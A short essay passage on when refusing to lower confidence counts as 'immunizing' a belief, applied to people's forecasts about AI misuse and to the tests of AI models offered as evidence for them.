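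The boundary between legitimate updating and immunization is vague in general, but it can be sharp for a particular person if she said beforehand what would change her confidence. If she said that a certain result would lower it, and she did not lower it when that result came, she has immunized her claim, whether or not other people would have chosen a stricter test. The same is true if she changed the test after seeing the result and kept her confidence where it was.

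Most people who have warned about AI misuse, or dismissed the warnings, never said beforehand what result would lower their confidence. They have broken no commitment, so it would be unfair to accuse them of immunization just because a year passed without an attack. But critics can fairly ask them now what result, short of an attack, would change their confidence and by how much. Those who are unsure can give a rough number and revise it openly. If they answer that no such result exists, their belief may still be true, but they can't claim that tests of AI models support it.
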